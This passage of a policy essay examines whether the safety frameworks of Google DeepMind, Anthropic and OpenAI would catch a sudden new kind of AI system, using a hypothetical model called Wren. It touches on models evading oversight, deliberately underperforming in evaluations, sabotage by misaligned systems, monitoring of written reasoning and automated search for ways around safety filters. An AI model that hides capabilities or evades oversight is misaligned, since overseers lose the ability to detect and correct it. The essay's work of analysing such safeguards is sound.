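The standard objection is that somebody would already have found such a method if it existed. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs are rare when there is a lot of money to be made, but he gives counterexamples, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin, which people could have come up with many years earlier.

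One reader of the post pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, roughly match it but do not substantially beat it. If very different designs perform about equally well, the reader argued, most of the gains probably come from scale. Another reader answered that the approach they all share might be what limits them, which is close to what Byrnes believes. Others doubted that the cortex is so special. They suggested that it may do much the same thing as a transformer, in which case a few additions to a language model might be enough.

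One reader argued that if language models fail to reach AGI, there is little reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and has not produced one. Another replied that experiments are getting cheaper. By this reader's rough estimate, a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. But this reader also thought that such arguments alone should not raise anyone's estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years much above 25%.

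Evidence since 2025 counts against one part of Byrnes's case, his argument that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human writing and so face a natural ceiling at what people already know. Reasoning models also learn by trial and reward, and Astra can find security flaws that nobody had found before, which is hard to reconcile with a low ceiling. This evidence does not rule out a more efficient method, and a later conversation, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, still discusses brain-like AI as a qualitatively different next generation.

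Byrnes has good reason to think that machines could learn far more efficiently than they do, because people already learn that way. He has much less evidence that a small group will reach this point suddenly and unnoticed, and one reader complained that this part rested only on his intuition. But the scenario poses a difficulty for Google DeepMind even if only part of it is right. Brain-like AI would learn, so it would probably count as part of the current paradigm on Albanie's loose reading, even though it would need little scaling. The company could then face a very unfamiliar system and still have reason to think that its promise to reconsider did not apply.

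### Long-term bets and work since 2025

Shah and colleagues support some research that might take longer to produce results, including agent foundations (the theory of what it is to pursue goals), the science of deep learning (why neural networks learn what they do) and formal methods (mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended). They leave these out of the main plan because they doubt that the results will be ready in time, but say they would be keen to add them once there is enough evidence that they work. After a paradigm shift, a theory of goals might still apply to almost any agent, but a science of deep learning would help only if the new system were still a deep neural network.

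Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call the 2025 plan the best place to read their team's overall vision and announce no change to its assumptions. They have added a roadmap for AI control, which means limiting the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned. They expect to rely on control next if models stop reasoning in readable text, so the team has begun to prepare for at least one of the changes that Wren represents.

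In other respects the team has moved closer to present technology. It used to favour more conceptual work that might apply to far more capable systems, and avoided the immediate priorities of Gemini, Google's main family of models. It now works closely with the Gemini teams because Shah and Farquhar think today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will substantially speed up AI research. This is sensible if AGI arrives soon by known methods, but it makes the plan depend more heavily on the assumption that the current paradigm continues.

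Some of the team's theoretical work would carry over better. The researchers have proved that any generally competent agent must learn a model of its world, and that an observer can infer the agent's beliefs from its behavior. They hope to turn these results into practical tools, which might be useful even on a system whose inner workings nobody understood.

The team also helped Epoch AI combine many benchmarks into a single measure of AI capability, mainly to detect an acceleration in progress. Of everything the team has described, this comes closest to a warning sign for a paradigm shift. The measure would show a sudden leap in capability whatever method caused it, provided someone ran the benchmarks on the new system.

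## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind promises in its research plan to reconsider its approach after a paradigm shift, but a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), governs the release of its models. Version 3.1 appeared on 17 April 2026, and according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, it was still the newest edition on 23 September. The framework covers four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and machine learning research combined with misalignment.

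Version 3.1 does not mention new architectures, new training methods or a change of paradigm, so readers can only infer from rules written for other purposes how the company would handle such a change.

### Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's framework has five capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. To set one, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then define the level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

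A model reaches the CBRN level if, in scenarios the company has drawn up, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". According to a footnote, the baseline for that help is a world without generative AI. The definition does not depend on how a model is built, and Wren could meet it in June. Its weakness is its reliance on the scenarios, since a new kind of system might help in a way nobody had foreseen.

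The highest research level applies to a model that could take over all the work of "any team" of Google's AI researchers at roughly the same cost. This level is also defined by ability, regardless of the system's design. But "any team" could mean one team or every team, and the difference would matter if a new method excelled at only one kind of research.

A model reaches a lower research level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress becomes substantially faster than in the past as a result. The company can therefore confirm that a model has reached this level only once the acceleration has begun. A model that nobody has used for research cannot reach it, however capable the model is.

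The definition of a frontier model is narrower than most of these thresholds. Google DeepMind defines such models as general systems "trained on a large data set", with abilities near or above those of other Google models. Read literally, this excludes the kind of brain-like system Byrnes describes if it learned from little data. It also excludes a specialised system dangerous only in biology. The company may assess models outside the definition, and probably would if one looked powerful, but it has not promised to.

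### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. The company gives no figure for the boundary between significant and severe harm. The CBRN level, one of two in the tier, concerns smaller attacks than the critical level does, but by the same group, people with low to medium resources.

The other is called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches it if it can discover and use relevant details of its own deployment, and get around basic oversight, well enough that without further safeguards the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This wording suits an unfamiliar system, because the less the company knows about it, the harder it is to rule this out.

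| | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | CBRN; research and misalignment | All four |
| Alert threshold just below it | No | Yes |
| Internal approval before outside release | Yes | Yes |
| Safety case | Not required | Required |
| Recommended security for the weights | None stated; the company judges what is adequate | Level 2+, 3 or 4 |

Once a model reaches the stealth level, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment, including in high-risk internal uses such as automating AI research. If the risk of internal use is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards. Its example is monitoring the model's written reasoning, which Wren would not produce. The company can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the relevant harmful tendencies. It would have little experience on which to base that judgement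 for the first system of a new kind.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the new levels an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

### When the company tests

Google DeepMind runs its full test, a critical capability assessment, before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It may skip the test for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk.

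Later versions get a quicker check, normally when a round of post-training ends. Staff look at the version's origin, size and general benchmark scores, among other things. They repeat the full assessment only if the version has meaningful new abilities or material gains and the company believes these could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

Unlike the sixfold compute trigger of 2024, these rules apply to a new method however little compute it uses. They would require a test of Wren before March. After that they work badly, like those of version 3.0, because Wren's training never ends. Google DeepMind treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from one "foundational training run". By June, much of Wren's ability might come from its customers' work, so one could argue that it had become a new model. But the rule for new models requires a test before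 first release, and Wren would already be on sale.

The framework also leaves a gap before a model's first outside release, which is the only firm deadline for the full assessment. Staff might use a new system for months before then. High-risk internal use needs approval if the model has reached one of the research levels, but someone must first establish that it has. The company does promise to manage risk "as appropriate" throughout development, and it may use its own research progress as evidence of whether a model is near these levels.

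The full assessment consists mainly of early-warning evaluations, each of which tests for a particular threat and measures how close a model is to a critical level. Staff try to approximate what other people will build with the model by giving it suitable software and enough computing time to answer. Each critical level has an alert threshold just below it. A model that reaches this threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

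In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind tied the alert threshold to a defined set of evaluations. Version 3.1 also allows expert opinion and other evidence, which would help if the existing tests did not suit a new system. When a model crosses the threshold, the company assesses the risk and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but the company may instead move the threshold if it finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

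### How it judges risk acceptable

A model that reaches no capability level counts as acceptable, because it "should not possess the capabilities" needed to contribute much to serious harm. This judgment depends heavily on the tests. If evaluators could not bring out an unfamiliar system's capabilities, the company could release it without any of the further checks.

If a model reaches a misuse level, the company must judge that its safeguards make the risk of outside release acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do and how often people have attempted such misuse. The last two factors would offer little guidance on the first system of its kind, because there might be no comparable public model and no record of misuse.

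At a critical level, Google DeepMind must also make a safety case, a requirement that could work for Wren. However, the company sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk and concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

These safeguard conditions apply to outside release and, at the research levels, to high-risk internal use. Further development requires only security that the company considers adequate. The framework would therefore not require Google DeepMind to stop training a model even if a breakthrough took it past every level.

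Google DeepMind comes closest to planning for the unforeseen when it explains why it does not settle its safeguards in advance. It "cannot always anticipate" what will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose the measures when a model reaches a given capability level. It could therefore devise new safeguards for Wren, but the framework does not require them to be ready when Wren arrives. With a familiar model, the company can at least start from the previous generation's safeguards.

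The framework's recommended security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, and all of them protect a model's weights from theft or tampering. Some measures, such as background checks on staff, might also help keep a cheap new method secret, but the framework sets no goal for protecting the method.

### The procedure applied to Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026. It released the model first to trusted cybersecurity partners, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. This launch resembles the small releases for which Google may skip a full assessment, but that does not show that Google skipped one.

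Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes the threats in each area of misuse and assesses the model against the critical level. For CBRN, it also separately assesses the model against the tracked level. Outside organisations ran tests as well. The CBRN section addresses whether the model detected that it was being evaluated and deliberately underperformed. The company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of research, although some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved.

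*Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the report's summary, which describes a significant step up in capability. Google DeepMind says in the summary that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and CBRN, or the tracked level for stealth. The company introduced new safeguards in response and built a system for monitoring AI agents. It acted without waiting for proof that the model was approaching those levels, which would also be the right policy for a system whose abilities were hard to measure.

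Mowshowitz found many of the report's scores hard to interpret. He observes that AI companies increasingly run a variety of tests and then judge the results as a whole, which he thinks works only if the company has a strong safety culture. An unfamiliar system would require even more judgement, but Google trained Argon with typical methods, so it did not pose that difficulty.

### Early warning and sudden jumps

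Early warning has worked much as intended for Gemini's cyber abilities. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates to November 2025, crossed the alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. It was more capable and also crossed the threshold but did not reach the critical level, according to an extract in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google DeepMind therefore had about ten months' notice before it launched Argon.

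This kind of notice depends on models improving in fairly small steps. Suppose the alert threshold is 60 on some scale and the critical level is 70. If successive models in a familiar line score 50, 62 and 68, the company gets two warnings before a model reaches 70. If the first model built by a new method scores 85, the company learns that it has passed both levels at the same time. A tracked level at 40 wouldn't help, because the new model would pass that too, and there would have been no weaker version to test first.

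The assessment before release could still catch the jump if its tests worked, so the public might be safe. But the company would already hold the weights of a dangerous model, perhaps without the recommended security, and its staff might already be using it.

Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". This is sensible when progress speeds up on a known kind of model. But estimating a rate takes at least two measurements, and the first model of a new kind provides only one. The alert thresholds therefore depend on much the same assumption of approximate continuity as the company's research plan.

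Google DeepMind presents the stealth level as the bottom tier of a scheme with the research levels above it, but a system could reach the research levels without first reaching the stealth level. For example, a program that searched for better training algorithms might greatly accelerate AI research without having any information about its own deployment. The framework has no tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation, so only the alert threshold gives notice of those risks.

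### Precursory capabilities

More detailed warning signs might help. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (January 2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, proposed building frameworks around precursory capabilities. These are the smaller abilities a model needs before it can have a dangerous one. He recommended that standards bodies draw up a common list of these capabilities, and suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, begin by seeking agreement among developers. He also wanted developers to commit to safety cases at several points during development and deployment, and to use them to adjust their safeguards and frameworks.

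Some precursors identified in today's models would carry over to a new kind of system because the task requires them. Any intruder, whether a person, a language model or Wren, has to find a way into a computer network and exploit it. Other precursors reflect how current models learn and might not carry over. A language model that can plan a cyberattack can usually also explain the plan and pass a general programming test, because it learned all three from similar material. A new system might have the dangerous ability without the other two, much as a chess program can beat any human player without being able to explain its moves.

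Even precursors that follow from the task do not guarantee advance warning, since a new method could give models several of them at once. But evaluators could use them to see which capabilities models still lacked. If current models could do every step of an attack except one, a method that supplied that step would be dangerous as soon as someone combined it with an existing model, so evaluators could test for that step first.

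Pistillo's safety cases would probably hold up better than his list after an unexpected change in how AI is built. Developers would have to make a safety case at a set point in development, so nobody would need to predict the order in which abilities will appear. Google DeepMind requires a safety case only after a model has reached a critical level.

### Review and revision

Google DeepMind promises to review its framework at least once a year. It will do so sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. A paradigm shift would presumably qualify, although the clause does not mention one. Counting from April 2026, the next review is due by April 2027. So far, the company has replaced each version within nine months.

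This is firmer than the research plan's promise to reconsider, which has no deadline. But the company commits only to a review, after which it "may" update its levels, tests and safeguards. It makes no special provision for a new kind of system that arrives during the review.

Google DeepMind's statements about new risks mostly concern new kinds of harm. In version 3.1 of the framework, the company promises to keep assessing "whether there are other risk domains where significant or severe risks may arise". Its web page *Frontier safety* says the company will develop the framework as it identifies "new and emerging risks", and its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says it will keep looking for "additional scenarios / paths to harm". None of these promises clearly covers Wren, which involves a familiar harm from an unfamiliar system.

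The framework leaves the review to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", without naming them. The Russian technology site iXBT, citing Quartz, reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) that Google was moving 90 specialists from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, its lobbying and public policy division, by early September. Their work includes assessing Gemini for weapons risks, and several feared for their independence and their access to the developers. Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, said that its work and access would not change. That access would matter most with a system like Wren, because the assessors would need its developers to explain how it worked before deciding how to test it.

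## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, like Google DeepMind, defines its weapons thresholds by what a model enables people to do. Its threshold for automated AI R&D (research and development done largely by AI systems) can also depend on why AI progress has sped up. Several of the company's firmest duties apply only to models that cross this threshold, so a new method that did not trigger the threshold would not trigger those duties either.

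Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still linked to it as the company's policy on 12 November. On 10 November, Anthropic had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in papers for its stock market listing, that it had met the automated R&D threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

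### Five versions in under five months

Anthropic still promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in *Version 3.0* (2026). It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for improving its safeguards, and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models.

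| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Complete rewrite; introduced Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the automated R&D threshold and the company's freedom to pause when no rule requires it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for novel weapons and the rules for reporting on single models |
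| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the automated R&D threshold; required the company to disclose when it redacts a public report |

Anthropic can evidently revise its policy quickly, but none of these changes concerned a new way of building AI, and version 3.4 has no clause on the subject.

### Thresholds for weapons and misalignment

Anthropic's first weapons threshold covers help for people with basic technical training, which the hypothetical Wren could give by June. The second covers new chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this second threshold if it could enable a well-funded team to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes.

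Anthropic uses "otherwise" to mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline makes gradual progress easier to see, because small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability even if no model was much better than the last. The baseline also works for a system with no predecessor. Neither weapons threshold mentions neural networks, training data or compute.

The threshold for misaligned AI depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do. It covers systems that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive, that people rely on heavily, and that have wide access to sensitive assets. A new system could therefore have the dangerous abilities for months and cross the threshold only when staff gave it important work. Once a system crosses the threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out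 sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

Unlike Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. If a new method produced an AI that was expert at hacking but had no other unusual ability, that AI might cross none of Anthropic's thresholds.

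### The two tests for automated research

Anthropic's automated R&D threshold covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, the company evaluates only AI research, because current systems are probably strongest there and progress is easier to assess. A system that excelled at designing weapons but was poor at machine learning would fit the threshold's description but could still fail both tests.

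One test is whether the company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for up to $5 billion a year would meet the test. The test applies regardless of how the system is designed or where the idea behind it came from.

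It is also a high bar, because a system that could do all the work except choosing what to study would not meet it. Anthropic used to have a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.4 does not include the entry-level threshold.

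The other test is for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. It has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more compute.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

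Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It also has to be twice the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

### What counts as a doubling

Doubled progress means two ordinary years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain, so a year of doubled progress brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. For any yearly gain G, progress is log G ÷ log 9 times as fast as in an ordinary year.

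The two middle rows below extend the example to other cases.

| Year | Compute | Efficiency | Total gain | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1.0 |
| Efficiency improves at double speed | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| A new method makes training ten times as efficient | 3× | 10× | 30× | 1.5 |
| Progress doubles | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2.0 |

If Wren only matched the previous best model with a tenth of the compute, that discovery would fall well short of a doubling. A doubling would require efficiency to improve 27-fold in a year if compute kept growing at its usual rate.

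The second row also helps explain why Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. Even if twice the productivity brought two years of efficiency gains in one, it would not by itself speed up the growth of compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found a much wider gap between productivity and progress in an 11-week investigation. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Yet since October 2025 the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown only 1.9 times as fast as before. The productivity figure came from informal polls and interviews, so exaggeration may explain part of the difference.

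METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Unlike effective compute, the index can cover a new kind of system without needing a trend line for the old design, as long as the system can be tested on those benchmarks.

### When people make the discovery

Under the wording of version 3.4, a human discovery that doubled the rate of progress would not by itself meet the test for dramatic acceleration, though Anthropic doesn't discuss this case. A system built on the discovery might still meet the replacement test if it could do the work of the whole research staff. Otherwise, Anthropic could have much faster progress and a very unfamiliar system without crossing the threshold.

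The condition about causes may be easier to meet than it looks, because automation only has to be a *plausible* cause of a substantial part of the doubling. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of criticisms that includes the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. With AI so involved in daily research, Anthropic would rarely be able to show that AI contributed nothing to a discovery.

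The third condition could still exclude a sudden breakthrough, even one made by an AI system. If a new method gave one large gain and progress then returned to its usual rate, there would be no trend towards greater acceleration. If people achieved a faster pace without much help from AI and sustained it for three generations of models, that pace could become part of the baseline, and later progress would have to be even faster to count as a doubling.

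Anthropic has already had trouble separating human causes from automated ones. According to Zinner, Anthropic's August Risk Report attributed the speedup of 2025 with fair confidence to factors other than AI, but said AI models played a key role in sustaining the faster trends. A paradigm shift might follow the same pattern, with people finding the new method and AI systems developing it.

The conditions fit the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. In that cycle, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. A single human discovery would not necessarily start it. But Anthropic gives another reason for the threshold, which is that rapid progress could make every other threat develop very quickly, and a human discovery could have that effect too.

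The July revision also addressed a case in which the rate of progress would have halved without AI, but AI tools kept it constant. AI would then have doubled the rate relative to what it would have been. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the slowdown and the speedup from AI might continue to offset each other. It admitted in the change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

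### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

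METR's broader study covered the months up to October. According to The Indian Express, it estimated the acceleration since October 2025 at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interpreted the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

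Over the same period, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and on 10 November it declared the threshold met. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, describes the same change between the two November filings.

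Anthropic could declare the threshold met early because the test covers progress it expects as well as progress it observes. This is useful when benchmark scores appear long after the research that produced them. But a forecast based on current trends would probably not include a method nobody had thought of, so Anthropic would have to rely mostly on observation to detect a paradigm shift. By its own account, it has failed to notice an acceleration in time before.

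Outsiders cannot fully check the forecast either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could show others how to go faster. He also promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

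### What depends on the threshold

Anthropic also plans to complete ambitious research projects on security for this level of capability, and to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats. These logs might also record an AI system inside the company coming up with a new method, provided somebody recognised the method's importance.

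Anthropic must also arrange a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and redactions prevent outside readers from judging the company's conclusions. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the automated R&D threshold. At least one outside reviewer must see each section of the report. Anthropic will ask the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days.

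This arrangement would help with a new method because outside experts could examine it. But the reviewers must not disclose confidential information, and Anthropic's examples of such information include a model's architecture, cost and size. The public might therefore read a thorough review of Wren without learning that the model worked on a new principle.

Anthropic's promises to delay development also depend mostly on this definition. They apply in two situations:

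- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it does.

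If only Anthropic made the breakthrough, it might be in the first of these situations. But it would need clear evidence about other companies' unpublished work, and it admits that it will often lack enough information. This evidence would be especially hard to find if the new method were cheap enough for many companies to try. If a reckless competitor made the breakthrough instead, neither situation would apply. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

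It is also unclear which models count as "highly capable" when the threshold is met through the pace of progress, because the label applies to a model and dramatic acceleration is a property of the company's research as a whole. On 9 November, the day before the declaration, Anthropic concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On a narrow reading, no identified model is yet highly capable, so neither the external review nor the promises to delay need apply to any current model. Zinner notes that Anthropic has removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The company says it is still evaluating what its declaration implies.

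### Risk Reports and the 30-day rule

Other duties apply whether or not a model has crossed the automated R&D threshold. Together they replace the compute trigger of the earlier versions.

| Duty | When it applies | Could it miss a new kind of system? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report | Every three to six months | Yes, if the danger appears just after the date the report covers |
| Analysis of a public model | On release of a model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed | Yes, if the model looks ordinary at release |
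| Analysis of an internal model | Within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that its misalignment or automated R&D risks could significantly exceed those it has publicly analysed | Yes, until somebody makes that decision |

A Risk Report covers every public model, however it was built. It may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so a report published on 10 June could cover Wren only as it was on 11 May, before it became dangerous. The next report might not appear until 10 December. Wren's release in March would require an earlier analysis only if the company already judged Wren significantly more capable than the models it had analysed.

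For internal models, the 30 days begin when the company makes its decision about the risk, not when training ends or staff first use the model. The rule sets no deadline for that decision. It also leaves out weapons risks, so it would not apply to an unreleased system whose only dangerous ability was in biology. At a minimum, Risk Reports must cover any internal model the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They must also review earlier decisions to use such models internally.

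Anthropic may defend a decision partly by comparing its models with those of other developers. If this argument is important to the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The argument would be weak for the first system of a new kind, because no competitor would offer anything comparable.

### Assumptions about how models work

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The argument is based partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models. It also draws on experiments with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong and an analysis of how Anthropic trained the models in the report. Anthropic also directly assessed the models' alignment.

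The direct assessment could carry over to a system like Wren if its methods worked on the new design. Experience with earlier models would be much weaker evidence, and Anthropic would have to redo its analysis of the training process. One limitation Anthropic lists for its case is that capabilities and tendencies can change suddenly as models grow larger. A change in how models are built could cause the same problem.

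At least one goal in the Roadmap depends little on architecture. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting such weaknesses. The goal covered filters against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic made the comparison on the biological ones. Since the filters screen requests and answers, the system should be useful for any model that communicates in text.

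These goals are not binding, but the company promises to grade its progress publicly. It says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has fallen short.

### Who can change the policy

The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, and so would probably be the first to judge whether an existing rule covered a new method. The officer and the chief executive together propose changes to the policy, and the board must consult the Trust before approving them. The Trust cannot veto a change, but it has indirect power because it can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

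In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. That would have prompted a review at some of the times when a new kind of system was most likely to appear. Version 3.4 has no equivalent promise, and Anthropic now updates the policy as it learns more.

### Strong arguments or fixed lists

Anthropic used to list specific controls for each safety level, but it says these lists proved too rigid. For future models, it instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. It still uses the levels to describe its present safeguards.

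This is a good reason, especially for a paradigm shift. If a list required a developer to monitor a model's chain of thought, the developer of Wren could not comply, and a regulator would gain nothing by insisting. Requiring a strong argument instead would let the developer propose something that suited the system. It would also prevent a developer from completing every item on an outdated list and then claiming that the system was safe.

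But rigidity can also protect people. If a company has promised not to release a model without certain safeguards, and those safeguards don't work on a new system, it must wait or openly change its promise. A flexible standard lets the company go ahead once it has convinced itself that doing so is safe. This objection to flexible standards is strongest when a system is unfamiliar, because its developer is then most likely to overlook a flaw in its own argument.

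Version 3.0 made the safeguards flexible, and it also made Anthropic's promise to stop depend on what its competitors do. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Flexible safeguards did not require this change, because a company could replace fixed lists with strong arguments and still promise to stop if its arguments failed.

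Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, think honesty about such constraints is better, on balance, than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. They value the added transparency of the Roadmap and Risk Reports, but point out that both still rely largely on self-reporting. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate compensating measures.

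METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this section of the first report, from February 2026, did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in his review of the August report. He thinks Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

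Both criticisms came from people who could read at least part of the company's reasoning, which is an advantage of publishing arguments instead of only promising controls. The case they criticised was about familiar models, and reviewers had years of earlier results to compare. The policy does not let outside reviewers block a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release may go ahead. The report needs approval from the board and the Trust only when comparisons with competitors play a major part.

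## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its 2026 additions

OpenAI kept version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, while Anthropic issued five versions of its own policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI still linked to version 2 on 1 September 2026, when it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had promised two weeks earlier to revise the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Instead, it supplemented the framework with a document for regulators in May and guidelines for training in September.

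### What OpenAI tracks

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI most closely watches three areas of capability, called Tracked Categories, and sets two thresholds in each. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing risk, while one at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat.

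| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Enables people with basic training to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help when connected to the right equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
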